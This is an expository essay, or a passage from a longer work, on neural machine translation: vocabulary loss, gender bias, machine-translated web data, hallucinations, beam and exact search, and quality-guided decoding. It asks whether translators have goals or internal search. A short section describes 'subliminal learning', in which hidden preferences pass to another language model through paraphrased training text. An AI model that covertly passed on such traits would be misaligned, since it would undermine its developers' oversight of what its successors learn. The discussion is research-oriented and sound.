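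These neural systems worked with whole words, which puts rare words at a disadvantage. In *Machine Translationese*, Vanmassenhove, Shterionov and Gwilliam (2021) repeated the work with systems that could build words from smaller pieces, and had those systems translate their own training sentences. The 1,000 most common French words made up 79.8% of the human text and 82.0% of the transformer's output. The share of words outside the 2,000 most common fell from 13.6% to 11.8%. The loss persisted, but it was smaller than the first study might suggest.

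The finding may not extend to current models writing freely. *SlopBench* (2026) applied the same diversity measure to recent language models, and every model scored higher than the human texts in every kind of writing tested. For emails, the models scored between 107.3 and 149.8, and the human corpus scored 101.5. In the other kinds of writing, differences in text length may explain part of the gap. A varied vocabulary within each text can also hide sameness across texts. One model with middling diversity repeatedly opened its texts the same way. For this reason, *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) argues that researchers should measure diversity over many texts and generations of models.

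### What would make a lean goal-driven

Word frequencies can explain the preference for "imagen" as well as the masculine default, and the details of the gender errors fit this explanation. Stanovsky and colleagues gave Google Translate the sentence "The janitor does not like the baker because she always messes up the kitchen." The Spanish translation had a male baker, "el panadero", followed by "ella", meaning "she". When they changed "the baker" to "the pretty baker", the system correctly produced "la panadera bonita". Adding "pretty" or "handsome" throughout the test raised its accuracy in Spanish from 53.1% to 63.5%. A system that combines associations between words could easily produce both translations, while a system with the goal of presenting bakers as men would be unlikely to keep "she" in the same sentence or switch to a female baker because of the word "pretty".

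Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tried a correction that changes how the encoder represents job titles, to remove the titles' association with either gender. In Ukrainian, the mechanic in the "they" sentence was a man in every sample before the correction and a woman in every sample after it. In the other three languages, the mechanic remained a man. This too looks more like disturbing a set of associations than interfering with an aim.

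A goal would leave different evidence, because a system with a goal can reach the same outcome in different ways. Suppose a translator had the goal of making readers think that mechanics are men. In Italian it could use a masculine noun. Finnish has no grammatical gender and uses one pronoun for "he" and "she", so the translator would have to add a male name or mention the mechanic's beard. We wouldn't expect a model that only leans toward the wording most frequent in its training text to add such details. If a model did add them in many languages, and patterns in its training text didn't explain the additions, the case for a goal would be much stronger.

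Researchers could then look for the cause inside the network. If the translator had a goal about the reader's beliefs, replacing its representation of the outcome should change both the noun in Italian and the added name in Finnish. If each tendency needed its own correction, separate habits would be the better explanation. None of the experiments on gender or vocabulary has produced evidence of such a goal.

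### Machine translations in later training data

A habit without a goal can still spread if other models learn from the translations. Thompson, Dhaliwal and colleagues (2024), in *A Shocking Amount of the Web is Machine Translated*, collected 6.4 billion sentences in 90 languages that had at least one translation elsewhere on the web. Of these, 57.1% belonged to sets of translations that covered three or more languages. The more languages a set covered, the worse its translations were, which suggests that machines produced most of them. Thompson and colleagues conclude that machine translation makes up a large part of all web text in languages with less material online. Their data date from 2017 to 2020, so the share may be quite different today.

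Some developers now use machine translations on purpose. *Dialects of Translationese Shape Language Model Learning* (2026) describes language models trained on web pages machine-translated into English. The variety of the vocabulary depended on the original language and was lowest in translations from Kinyarwanda.

Recycled text weakens the third step of the argument, because the corpus is no longer written only by people. Suppose people use "imagen" 60% of the time, a translation program uses it every time, and half of the next corpus comes from the program. The word's frequency in that corpus is then 80%. Even if neither the program nor the new model has a preference, a new model that matches this frequency exactly will use the word 20 percentage points more often than people do, and the loss won't penalise the difference.

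Recycled translations might also pass on something less visible, like the love of dolphins. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeated the paraphrasing result with a preference for tigers in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model, so the effect isn't limited to one company's model. A single direction in the network's internal activity accounted for the transfer. But the model that wrote the paraphrases and the model that learned from them started out the same, and Gisler and colleagues describe the evidence for transfer between different models as mixed. Translations on the web come from many systems, which would probably dilute any such preference. The danger seems greater when a developer trains a new version of a translator on millions of sentences from the old one.

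Across the web, people's choices about what to translate may matter more than any bias in the translators. Thompson and colleagues had linguists sort 10,000 English sentences by topic. Conversation and opinion made up 22.5% of the sentences that appeared in only two languages and 40.1% of those that appeared in eight or more. Most of the conversation and opinion sentences that the researchers traced from the second group came from low-quality articles, on subjects such as deciding to be happy or tips for new boat owners. The publishers probably released them in many languages to earn money from advertising.

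## What a translation model does when the source stops guiding it

A source text narrows a translation model's choices only if the model can interpret it. Users also paste in typing errors, web addresses, nonsense and languages the model has barely learned. The model still produces a translation, because training has never rewarded it for anything else.

### The language model inside the decoder

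A translation decoder learns a lot about the target language that doesn't depend on any particular source. After "a pesar", Spanish nearly always continues with "de", and a network that has learned this has a lower loss wherever the phrase occurs. Bayes' rule separates such knowledge from what the source adds:

$$p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}, x) = p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}) \times \frac{p(x \mid y_1, \dots, y_t)}{p(x \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})}.$$

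The first factor is the probability a language model would give the next token without the source. The fraction measures how much more probable the source becomes once we know the next token of the translation. Suppose "verde" follows "Llegó la bruja" 1% of the time in Spanish text. An English source about a green witch might be 95 times more probable if the translation continues with "verde", which raises the probability of "verde" from 1% to 95%.

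If the source is instead "xq xq xq", no Spanish word makes it more or less probable, so the fraction is 1 for every word and the probability of "verde" goes back to 0.01. With an uninformative source, the ideal translator is a language model of the target language.

A real network approximates these probabilities only for sources like those in its training data. Strings like "xq xq xq" are rare there, so the loss hardly affects what the network does with them. It might write typical Spanish regardless of the string, respond to some accidental feature of it, or copy it, as translation models sometimes do under very wide beam searches. Its language model is also narrower than one trained on open text, because it learned only from texts that people have translated.

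### The prophecies of 2018

In 2018, the technology news site Motherboard reported that typing "dog" 19 times into Google Translate and translating it from Maori into English produced a warning about the Doomsday Clock, the end times and the return of Jesus. Strings of "ag", translated from Somali, became sentences about cubits and the "sons of Gershon". Kelleher (2018) covered the story for Fortune on 21 July in *Google Translate’s AI Is Rendering Gibberish Into Spooky Religious Prophecies*. Some people on Twitter blamed demons, and Reddit users wondered whether Google had trained the system on private messages.

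Alexander Rush, who studied machine translation at Harvard, gave Motherboard a simpler explanation. Google had switched to neural translation a few years earlier. A neural network of this kind learns almost entirely from text that looks like human language, so it learns to produce text that looks like human language whatever the input. If the input is very different from the training examples, the output may be fluent but unrelated to it.

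Sean Colbath, a translation researcher at BBN Technologies, suggested that the outputs sounded religious because Google may have trained on the Bible, which is available in many languages. Little other translated text exists in Somali, Hawaiian or Maori. Some of the Somali outputs resembled Old Testament passages, such as Numbers 3:18, which names the sons of Gershon. Google's spokesperson denied using private messages and said that nonsense input had produced nonsense output, but declined to say whether the training data included religious texts.

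Colbath's explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. It also can't be complete, because the Doomsday Clock dates from 1947 and any religious texts behind that output must have included modern ones. The source may still have had a little influence too. Repeating "dog" nineteen times gives no information about what the translation should contain, but a request to translate from Maori is still a clue to the kind of English that usually follows.

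### Measuring the influence of the source

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, estimated how much each prediction depends on the source and how much on the prefix, meaning the translation so far. They adapted layerwise relevance propagation, a method from image recognition. It starts with the network's score for its preferred next token and divides that score among the units in the layer below, then among the units below those, until it reaches the input tokens. Each unit's share goes to its inputs in proportion to their positive contributions. If a unit holds 0.6 of the total and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1, they receive 0.45 and 0.15. The total stays constant, so at every step $t$

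$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{prefix}) = 1.$$

The source has all the influence on the first token, because there is no prefix yet. In a network trained on one million English-French sentence pairs, the source's share of the influence then declined as the translation progressed. Voita and colleagues had expected this, because a longer prefix makes it clearer which source tokens to use, and the network has to do more to keep the sentence fluent.

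They then gave the network an English sentence together with the beginning of an unrelated French one. The source's share fell sharply at every position, even when that beginning was only one token long.

Voita and colleagues compared networks trained on between 1 million and 30 million sentence pairs. Those trained on more data generally relied more on the source and concentrated on fewer of its tokens. This fits the prophecies, which were strangest in languages with little translated text.

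The training method also mattered. Ordinary training always supplies a correct prefix, so the network is never trained to recover from its own mistakes. Voita and colleagues also tried minimum risk training, which scores the network's own candidate translations against the reference. When given an unrelated prefix, the resulting network relied on the source more than any of the others did. Training on scores may put more pressure on a network to plan, but here it also tied the output more closely to the source.

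These results show general patterns. *Source and Target Contributions to NMT Predictions*, Voita's summary of the work, warns that the method can be inaccurate for individual predictions, and it does not interpret the absolute size of the shares. *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection* (2023) criticizes the use of unrelated prefixes because the failures they cause are artificial. In its tests, the source's total share was a weaker sign of failure than how the network distributed that share. When a translation went wrong, the network tended to keep drawing on the same few source tokens from one output token to the next, so a failing translator may still use the source, but badly.

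### Hallucinated translations and their causes

Researchers call a translation a hallucination if its content is detached from the source. In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro, Voita and Martins (2022) describe a network of theirs that translated a German complaint about expensive bus and underground tickets, especially in Stockholm, as "The hotel is located in the centre of Stockholm, close to the train station." Other hallucinations repeat the same words, such as "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." A mistranslated name doesn't count, because the output still follows the source.

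Memorisation seems to be one cause of hallucination. Raunak, Menezes and Junczys-Dowmunt (2021), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation*, trained ten German-English networks on different parts of one corpus. They counted a sentence pair as memorised if networks that had trained on it translated it much better than networks that hadn't. They then added each of 30 common words, one at a time, to the start of each German sentence. At least one of these words caused a hallucination in 51 of the 100 most memorised sentences, but in only 1 of 100 others. The gap shrank to 8 against 4 when the measure of memorisation counted only exact matches with the reference as good translations.

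Mismatched training pairs are another cause. Raunak and colleagues added 21,000 such pairs to a corpus of 160,000, so mismatched pairs made up about 12% of the total. They tested each resulting network on 21 German sentences from the same domain as the mismatched pairs.

| Mismatched pairs added | Result on the 21 sentences | BLEU on the ordinary test |
|---|---|---|
| None | No hallucinations | 33.65 |
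| Different sources, different translations | 7 hallucinations | 33.75 |
| Different sources, 21 translations repeated | 9 hallucinations, 8 of them copied from the training data | 33.26 |
| 21 sources repeated, different translations | 16 repetitive outputs | 34.03 |

The last row closely matches the case where the source carries no information. In training, the network saw each of these 21 sources with a thousand unrelated translations, so it could do no better than predict English without the source. Its outputs were repetitive, as those of open-text models often are under beam search. In the third row, a sentence about an unpleasant situation became "the football player said that he had never experienced a victory like this."

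The percentages are very rough because there were only 21 test sentences, and the networks translating into German hallucinated less. The BLEU scores barely changed, so a developer who looked only at the ordinary test would have missed the problem.

Hallucinations may also stem from particular parts of the network. Yan, Meng and Zhou (2022), in *Probing Causes of Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translations*, found that they often accompany a deficient encoder and vulnerable cross-attention. Bad data could produce both weaknesses, so the finding doesn't rule it out as a cause.

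### How often translators hallucinate

Hallucination rates vary widely with the languages involved. In *Hallucinations in Large Multilingual Translation Models*, Guerreiro, Alves and colleagues (2023) tested the M2M family, a group of networks trained on 7.5 billion sentence pairs in 100 languages. They also tested SMaLL100, a small network distilled from the largest M2M model, that is, trained to reproduce its outputs. The table gives average rates for translation into and out of English, with medians in brackets for the languages with the least training data.

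| Network | Little data | Moderate data | Plentiful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| M2M, 418 million parameters | 15.2% (2.9%) | 0.25% | 0.025% |
| M2M, 12 billion parameters | 11.2% (2.2%) | 0.03% | 0% |
| SMaLL100, 330 million parameters | 2.4% (0.6%) | 0.06% | 0.005% |

The median hallucination rates are much lower than the averages because a few language pairs have extremely high rates. A medium-sized M2M model hallucinated in nearly half of its translations from Romanian into Armenian and from Afrikaans into Zulu, directions for which it had little or no training data.

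SMaLL100 did far better than larger related models where data were scarce. It had trained on the same number of sentences for every language pair, and its decoder had 3 layers instead of 12. Guerreiro and colleagues suggest that a shallow decoder has to rely more on the encoder's representation of the source, so the model's design may have helped as well as its training data. They also note that hallucinations are much rarer in translation than in tasks such as summarisation, possibly because translation is less open-ended.

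Hallucinations were also rare in a translator built from a large language model. Tang, Chatterjee and Garg (2025) used ALMA-7B-R, a translator based on Llama 2, to translate half a million English news sentences into five languages (*Mitigating Hallucinated Translations in Large Language Models with Hallucination-focused Preference Optimization*). An automatic detector flagged 0.01% of the German translations, 0.04% of the Czech and Russian, 0.08% of the Icelandic and 0.46% of the Chinese. In a separate sample, native speakers confirmed serious errors in 87% of the flagged German translations and 97% of the flagged Chinese ones. Quotation marks, web addresses and phrases in capitals made hallucinations more likely.

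Tang and colleagues then trained the model to prefer good translations over its own hallucinated ones. Its hallucination rate fell by 96% on average, and by 89% in three languages that this training hadn't covered. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so newer translation models may hallucinate less even without this training.

These figures can't show whether translators based on large language models are more prone to hallucination than dedicated ones, as Tang and colleagues describe them, because the two studies used different texts and detectors. The kinds of failure also differ. When Guerreiro and colleagues tested ChatGPT in 2023, it often used the wrong language, added text or failed to translate at all. *Finding the Translation Switch* (2026) counts refusals and irrelevant text as hallucinations, which would include answering a question instead of translating it. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*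 (2026) describes fluent additions that are only partly or minimally detached from the source. Readers may find these harder to notice than a mention of a football player in an unrelated document.

### Where the constraint comes from

Cross-attention lets the decoder use the source at every step, but the weights determine how much the source affects the output. Training gives the source a strong influence when the source helps predict the reference. Raunak and colleagues' networks all had the same design and loss, and they still translated well on the ordinary test. Changing the training pairs was enough to weaken the source's influence on the translations of some other sentences.

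The low-entropy argument therefore applies only to inputs similar to the training data. When the source is nonsense or in a language the model has barely learned, it may no longer determine which word is right, and the training data includes few or no such cases. A translation model then has roughly as many possible outputs as an open-text model, and its narrow task gives little assurance about which one it will produce.

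### Whether fluent nonsense is evidence of a goal

A model can have more room to express a goal without having one. If the training data contained many sentences about the end of the world, language statistics are enough to explain why the model produces a fluent one. A goal would have to steer the output towards the same outcome when circumstances changed, whereas most hallucinations disappear after a slight disturbance.

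In *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack*, Guerreiro and colleagues took 200 translations in which their network had low confidence, which was the best warning sign of hallucination that didn't require a reference translation. They produced ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, then used an automatic quality metric to choose among them. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and hallucinations fell to about a third of their previous number. The network could usually translate these sentences, and the researchers attribute most of the hallucinations to "bad luck" in generation.

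Fully detached hallucinations were the hardest to correct. Some recur, which can look more purposeful, but the recurring toxic sentences in the 2023 study of multilingual models match web text used to build the training data. More than one in eight hallucinations in Tamil contained toxic language. The same toxic sentences appeared for several unrelated sources and in more than one model, and larger models didn't always produce fewer of them. The researchers found those exact sentences in the web text, already paired with sources as reference translations.

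## Beam search and what it shows about the network

A strange translation can come from the network's probabilities or from how a program turns them into text. The program usually uses beam search, which Stap (2025), in *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation*, traces back to 1970s AI research. Beam search compares candidate translations and selects from them, so a system that uses it performs an explicit search regardless of what its network has learned.

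### The algorithm

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the algorithm in a standard form. For a beam of size $k$, the program does the following:

1. Start with one partial translation, which is empty and has a score of 0.
2. Run the network on each unfinished partial translation to get the probability of every token in the vocabulary as the next one.
3. Make a new candidate for each of these tokens by adding the token to the partial translation and the logarithm of its probability to the score.
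4. Keep the $k$ candidates with the highest scores, including any finished ones, and discard the rest.
5. If the best candidate ends with the end-of-text marker, output it. Otherwise, return to step 2.

Adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying probabilities, so a finished candidate's score is the logarithm of the probability the network gives the whole translation. With $k = 1$, the method is called greedy decoding because it takes the most probable token at every step and never revises a choice. Programs differ in when they stop searching. *A Call for Clarity in Beam Search* (2022) describes widely used software that waits until it has $k$ finished candidates and then returns the best of them.

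Suppose a system has to translate the German "Guten Appetit" into two English tokens. For the first token, the network gives "Enjoy" a probability of 0.6 and "Bon" 0.4. After "Enjoy", it spreads its probability over words such as "dinner", "lunch" and "everything", the most probable of which gets only 0.3. After "Bon", it gives "appétit" 0.9. Greedy decoding takes "Enjoy" and produces a translation with probability $0.6 \times 0.3 = 0.18$. With a beam of two, the program keeps both first tokens and then finds "Bon appétit", with probability $0.4 \times 0.9 = 0.36$.

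### Where the comparing happens

A few lines of ordinary code compare 0.18 with 0.36. The network only supplies the four probabilities, and a printed table of the same numbers would lead to the same translation. When the network computes the probability of "appétit", its input is the source and "Bon", and doesn't include the other candidate. For a translation of 25 tokens and a beam of 5, the program runs the network on about 125 partial translations, and only the program has all the scores.

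A system using beam search can pass over the more probable first word for one that leads to a better ending. This behavior is real lookahead, but it isn't evidence that the network itself looks ahead.

Ordinary training doesn't use beam search, so the training loss is the same whether developers later decode with a beam of 1 or 100. Hubinger and colleagues suggested that hard-coded search might leave a network less to gain from searching internally. That can't apply to a beam that developers add only after training, because such a beam doesn't affect the weights.

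### What exact search finds

Beam search can miss the most probable translation, called the mode, because the beginning of that translation may drop out of the beam. To find out how often this happens, Stahlberg and Byrne needed a search that always finds the mode. They used the fact that every added token lowers a translation's probability. Once the program has one complete translation, it can therefore discard any partial translation that is already less probable, along with all its continuations. In the example, having found "Bon appétit" at 0.36, it could discard a first token with a probability of 0.3 without checking what comes next. Stahlberg and Byrne started from the result of an ordinary beam search and searched everything that could still be more probable.

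They tested an English-German transformer on 2,169 sentences.

| Decoding method | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the mode | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For over half of the sentences, the most probable translation had no words, only the end marker. Beam search is designed to find the most probable translation, and it produced reasonable German because it usually failed to do so. Widening the beam to 100 made decoding ten times slower, and the search still missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of sentences.

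Long sentences were the worst affected, and the most probable translation was empty for almost every sentence of more than 40 tokens. A larger and more carefully tuned transformer reduced the problem but still gave the empty translation the highest probability for 25.8% of sentences.

Stahlberg and Byrne then ruled out very short translations by requiring each one to be at least a quarter as long as the source. Many of the most probable translations were still less than half as long as the source. When they instead required each translation to be as long as the beam search output, exact search and beam search both scored 37.0 BLEU on the sentences for which they could run this test. Most of the loss in quality from exact search therefore seems to come from comparing translations of different lengths.

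### Why no words can beat thirty

A long translation is at a disadvantage because its probability is a product of many factors. Suppose a good translation has thirty tokens and the network gives each of them a probability of 0.75. The probability of the whole translation is then

$$0.75^{30} \approx 0.00018.$$

If the network gives the end marker a probability of 0.001 at the first position, the empty output is more than five times as probable as the good translation. With these numbers, a translation is more probable than the empty output only if it has 24 tokens or fewer.

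The network gives a total probability of 0.999 to outputs that contain words, but divides this among thousands of them. An empty translation can therefore be more probable than any other single output, even if the network doesn't rate it as a good translation. Random sampling from the network would produce an empty translation about once in a thousand attempts.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) examines a Chinese-English translator whose measured probability of an empty output was about 1 in 10,000 for short sentences and only slightly lower for long ones. The probability of any one full translation falls much faster as sentences get longer.

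Shi, Xiao and Knight (2020), in *Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs*, looked for the cause in how developers train these networks. One suspect was label smoothing, a common technique that trains the network to hold back a little probability from the correct token (a tenth, in their experiments) and spread it over the rest of the vocabulary. Their German-English results imply the following probabilities for a typical 20-word translation:

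| Training | 20-word translation | Empty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Without label smoothing | 0.00034 | 0.00013 |
| With label smoothing | 0.00004 | 0.00008 |

Label smoothing slightly lowered the probability of the empty translation, but it lowered the probability of the full translation much more, because the small reduction at each token compounds over twenty tokens.

The training data contained no empty translations, so even this much probability for the end marker at the first position is odd. Shi and colleagues traced it to using a single end marker for sentences of every length. The network has to make the same marker very probable where the sentence should end and very improbable everywhere else, and it does this imperfectly. When they gave each sentence length its own marker, the share of empty German-English translations under a beam of 512 fell from 52.5% to 2.5%.

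Better engineering can therefore fix much of this fault, but even a perfect predictor can have a bad mode. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023) show this with a calculation in *MAP's not dead yet*. Suppose a short sentence has 20 equally good translations, and a fraction $\epsilon$ of the training examples contain one of 10 equally common bad outputs instead. Each good translation has probability $(1-\epsilon)/20$ and each bad output $\epsilon/10$, so a bad output becomes the mode only if more than a third of the examples are faulty. A scientific abstract might have $2^{100}$ equally good versions. One faulty example in $10^{29}$ would then be enough to make a bad output the mode, although sampling from the same predictor would almost never produce it.

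### Wide beams and copied sentences

Exact search is too slow for everyday use, but widening the beam brings translations closer to the mode and causes similar problems. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation* (2017), Koehn and Knowles found that quality peaked at a beam of 4 for Czech-English and about 30 for English-Romanian, then fell at wider beams, mainly because the translations became shorter. This surprised researchers because older phrase-based systems had benefited from beams of 100 to 500, as *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) notes.

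Ott and colleagues found another cause in the training data. In 1.1% to 2.0% of their training pairs, the "translation" was largely a copy of the source. To measure the effect, they took an English-German corpus without copies, replaced a chosen share of the translations with copies of the source, and trained new networks. Copies in 1% of pairs lowered the score at a beam width of 20 by 3.3 BLEU. When 10% of pairs were copies, the score fell by more than half at every beam width they tried except greedy decoding.

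Ott and colleagues' English-French network gave the first word of a copy of the source sentence a low probability, about what the share of copies in its training data would suggest. After three copied words, it gave each further word of the copy a probability close to 1. For example, if the first word of a copy has a probability of 0.01 and each of the next 24 words has 0.99, the whole copy has a probability of $0.01 \times 0.99^{24} \approx 0.0079$. That is roughly ten times the probability of a correct 25-token translation at 0.75 per token, which is about 0.00075. A narrow beam drops the copy at the first step because several French words are more probable there than the English one. A wide beam keeps it, and by the end of the sentence the copy has the highest score.

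Wider beams improved the translations when the training data was clean. Filtering the full corpus and discarding outputs that overlapped heavily with the source also prevented most of the loss in quality from wider beams. So some of that loss comes from mistakes in the corpus, which the network had learned to predict.

### Fewer choices, fewer search errors

The trouble almost disappears in grammar correction, where the source sentence leaves less choice of output. Stahlberg and colleagues compared the two tasks, using exact search to check the beam's results. In grammar correction, any beam wider than 10 found the model's most probable output for every sentence. In translation, even a beam of 500 missed it for more than 20% of sentences in each language pair. Translation quality peaked at a beam of 4 and then dropped sharply, whereas the quality of corrections levelled off at a beam of about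 10.

Finding the mode also took less computation in grammar correction than in translation. With a limit of 1,000 runs of the network per sentence, exact search finished nearly all of the corrections but only about half of the translations. Within translation, sentences that people translated in more varied ways led to more search errors, even among sentences of similar length.

The difference seems likely to come from how much choice the source leaves, though the two networks also had different training data. *A Continuum of Generation Tasks for Investigating Length Bias and Degenerate Repetition* (2022) supports this explanation with a wider range of tasks. In its experiments, the bias in output length grew as tasks became less constrained, and it affected the most probable output but generally not random samples.

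### Why search damages open text

*The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes directed generation, where the output is a constrained transformation of an input, from open-ended generation, such as continuing a story. Translation is directed, and beam search usually works well for it, but it produced much worse text in open-ended generation. Given a news item about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, GPT-2 Large with a beam width of 32 soon repeated the name of Mexico's national university over and over.

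Holtzman and colleagues had the same model continue 5,000 web texts using different decoding methods. They measured how predictable the results were to the model (their perplexity) and how many ended in a repeating loop.

| Text | Perplexity | Ended in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 12.38 | 0.28% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.50 | 73.66% |
| Beam of 16 | 1.48 | 28.94% |
| Random sampling | 22.73 | 0.22% |
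| Nucleus sampling | 13.13 | 0.36% |

The beam search text had far higher probability than the human text, so the poor results don't come from a failure to find probable text. Each time a phrase appears, the model gives it a higher probability of appearing again. With beams of 64 or more, the most probable continuation was instead to stop immediately.

Holtzman and colleagues suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so ordinary writing keeps moving to less predictable but more informative words. A text that follows the most probable path throughout gives its reader little information, which is less of a problem in translation because the source supplies the content.

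Their remedy, nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a threshold such as 0.95, and draws the next token from that set at random. If the leading tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.07, the program keeps these three and discards the rest. This excludes the thousands of very unlikely tokens that make pure random sampling incoherent, without always choosing the most predictable word.

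Empty modes also occur in open-text models. Yoshida and colleagues ran exact search on LLaMA-7B, a general language model, and found an empty mode for 70.7% of 1,000 instructions. For two versions fine-tuned to answer users, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. LLaMA's non-empty modes were mostly answers to factual questions with a single right answer, which again suggests that the number of good outputs affects whether the mode is empty.

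### What the score measures

A wider beam finds more probable translations. This improves the output when beams are small but makes it worse when they are wide, so a translation's probability is not a measure of its quality. The loss trains the network to estimate how often a particular text would turn up as the reference, and the probability is that estimate rather than a goal of translating well. A good wording that is one of thousands would rarely be the reference, so its probability should be low.

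This doesn't show that the network has no goal or search inside it. Many imperfect measures of quality break down when a program searches hard enough for a high score, including measures that people chose as objectives. If a network did compare several translations internally, training would still push its output probabilities towards the frequencies in the corpus. Its single most probable output could still be an empty translation, for the reasons Yoshida and colleagues give.

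The benefit of a small beam also doesn't show that the network can't look ahead. If 60% of human translators began with "Enjoy" and then chose different endings, a perfect predictor would give "Enjoy" a probability of 0.6, and greedy decoding would still end with a translation of probability 0.18. The beam makes up for a weakness of greedy decoding, which may not come from any error in the network.

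A model that does badly with beam search doesn't necessarily look ahead internally, either. In the 2020 debate about GPT-3, one participant wondered whether OpenAI had left out beam search because the model already looked ahead internally. Another replied that beam search had worked badly with networks of this kind since at least 2015, when they were small and wrote one character at a time. Beam search tends to produce repetitive text, which is enough to explain why it failed on GPT-3 as well.

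Shi and colleagues recall an earlier experiment on an older translation network, in which a single unit counted the source words as the network encoded them and then counted the target words as it produced them. The end marker became highly probable at about the point where the two counts matched. Counting words requires neither search nor a goal, but this result shows that a network can keep track of how much it has left to write, which nobody could have learned from beam search results alone.

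### How current systems decode

Dedicated translation systems still usually use small beams. Stap reports that beams of 4 to 10 are still the most common in production, and *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation* (2026) gives 3 to 5 as typical widths for small beams, which generally beat greedy decoding. Width may matter less for language models adapted to translation. In one such model, *Salute the Classic* (2024) found that a wider beam increased overlap with the reference translation but barely changed a score based on meaning.

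Conversational and creative systems have largely abandoned beam search, according to *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), so a chatbot asked for a translation probably produces it by some form of sampling. *A Thorough Examination of Decoding Methods in the Era of LLMs* (2024) found that sampling generally suits open-ended tasks, while deterministic methods suit tasks such as translation.

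Some systems sample several translations of the same source and choose the one with the highest estimated quality, rather than searching for the highest probability as beam search does. In *Ladders in Chaos* (2026), a language model writes the candidates and a separate quality metric picks one without using a reference translation. As in beam search, a program outside the network compares the candidates.

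## Search guided by quality scores, and how it moves into the weights

A translation model can give a bad translation a higher probability than a good one. *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability* (Freitag, Grangier and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of the German sentence "Der Ausbruch sei 'mit Ansage' gekommen". Beam search produced "The outbreak came 'with announcement'", which copies the German idiom word for word and makes little sense. One human translator wrote that the outbreak occurred "predictably", and another that it happened "on cue". The model gave both a far lower probability than its own literal version. To find translations like the human ones, a program has to search by something other than the model's probability.

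### Minimum Bayes risk decoding

Minimum Bayes risk decoding chooses the candidate that agrees best, on average, with everything else the network might have written. Let $u(h, y)$ be the score that a quality metric gives to a candidate $h$ when $y$ serves as the reference. From a set of candidates $\mathcal{H}$, the program picks

$$h^* = \operatorname{arg\,max}_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{y} u(h, y)\, p(y \mid x).$$

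Ideally $p(y \mid x)$ would be the probability that a human translator writes $y$. Nobody knows that probability, so the program uses the network's.

Suppose a network assigns a probability of 0.28 to an empty output and 0.24 to each of three paraphrases. The metric gives 1 for identical texts, 0.8 for two different paraphrases, and 0 for a paraphrase and the empty output.

| Output | Probability | Expected similarity |
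|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.28 | $0.28 \times 1 = 0.28$ |
| Each paraphrase | 0.24 | $0.24 \times 1 + 2 \times 0.24 \times 0.8 \approx 0.62$ |

The empty output is the single most probable one, but any of the paraphrases gets a much higher score because it matches the other paraphrases well. Scoring outputs this way removes the disadvantage good translations have when their probability is split among many wordings.

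A program can't sum over every possible translation, so it draws a random sample from the network and uses the same sample both as candidates and as stand-in references. Freitag and colleagues drew 1,000 translations for each sentence, which meant a million comparisons. Comparing each candidate with only five others cut this to 5,000, and the result still scored much better than beam search on the metric used for the comparisons.

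Professional translators then marked errors in the English-German output, with most minor errors counting as 1 point and major ones as 5. The choice of metric mattered as much as the change from beam search to minimum Bayes risk decoding. Beam search averaged 2.03 error points per sentence. Minimum Bayes risk decoding averaged 1.57 with one version of BLEURT, a neural metric trained on human ratings, and 1.86 with BLEU. It did worse than beam search, at 2.45, with YiSi, which compares words by their vectors in a language model. A human translation scored 0.39.

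The method also needs a good network. With a smaller one, minimum Bayes risk decoding raised the BLEURT score slightly, from 69.7 to 70.5, but the average rating from professional translators fell from 4.31 to 3.55 on a scale of 0 to 6.

### Reranking and tree search

Reranking is a simpler method in which the program samples complete translations, scores each with a metric that needs no reference, and outputs the best. For 1,000 candidates this takes 1,000 scores instead of the million needed to compare them all with each other, but it loses the check those comparisons provide. When Freitag and colleagues reranked their samples with two such metrics, professionals rated the results 4.05 and 3.44, compared with 4.47 for beam search. Some of the chosen translations were unrelated to the source.

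Reranking works only on finished translations. Leblond, Alayrac and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Translation Decoding beyond Beam Search*, also used a value function, which estimates the final score of a translation that is still unfinished. To train it, they had an ordinary translation network translate its training sentences and scored the results. A second network then learned from these examples to predict both the next token and the final score.

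A beam search can combine the two predictions. If $v$ is the predicted score of a partial translation of $t$ tokens and $w$ is the weight on it, the program ranks partial translations by

$$(1 - w)\,\frac{1}{t} \log p(y_1, \dots, y_t \mid x) + w\,v.$$

In the "Guten Appetit" example, the network gave "Enjoy" a probability of 0.6 and "Bon" 0.4. Suppose the value function predicts a final score of 0.5 after "Enjoy" and 0.9 after "Bon". With $w = 0.9$, the combined score is about 0.40 for "Enjoy" and 0.72 for "Bon", so even a beam of one would start with "Bon".

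Tree search looks further ahead by growing a tree of possible continuations before choosing each token. The program repeatedly follows a promising branch to its end, adds a new node there, uses the network to estimate that node's value and next-token probabilities, and passes the value back up the branch. A branch is promising if its value is high, or if the network gives it a high probability and the program has seldom tried it. When the budget runs out, the program takes the first token of the best branch and repeats the search for the next token.

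Leblond and colleagues tried these methods with two kinds of score. BLEU needs a reference translation, which nobody has when translating. Multilingual BERTScore, which they designed as an imperfect illustration, compares the translation directly with the source by matching words with similar vectors. In this English-German table, each search was run to maximize the score in its column.

| Method | BLEU | Multilingual BERTScore |
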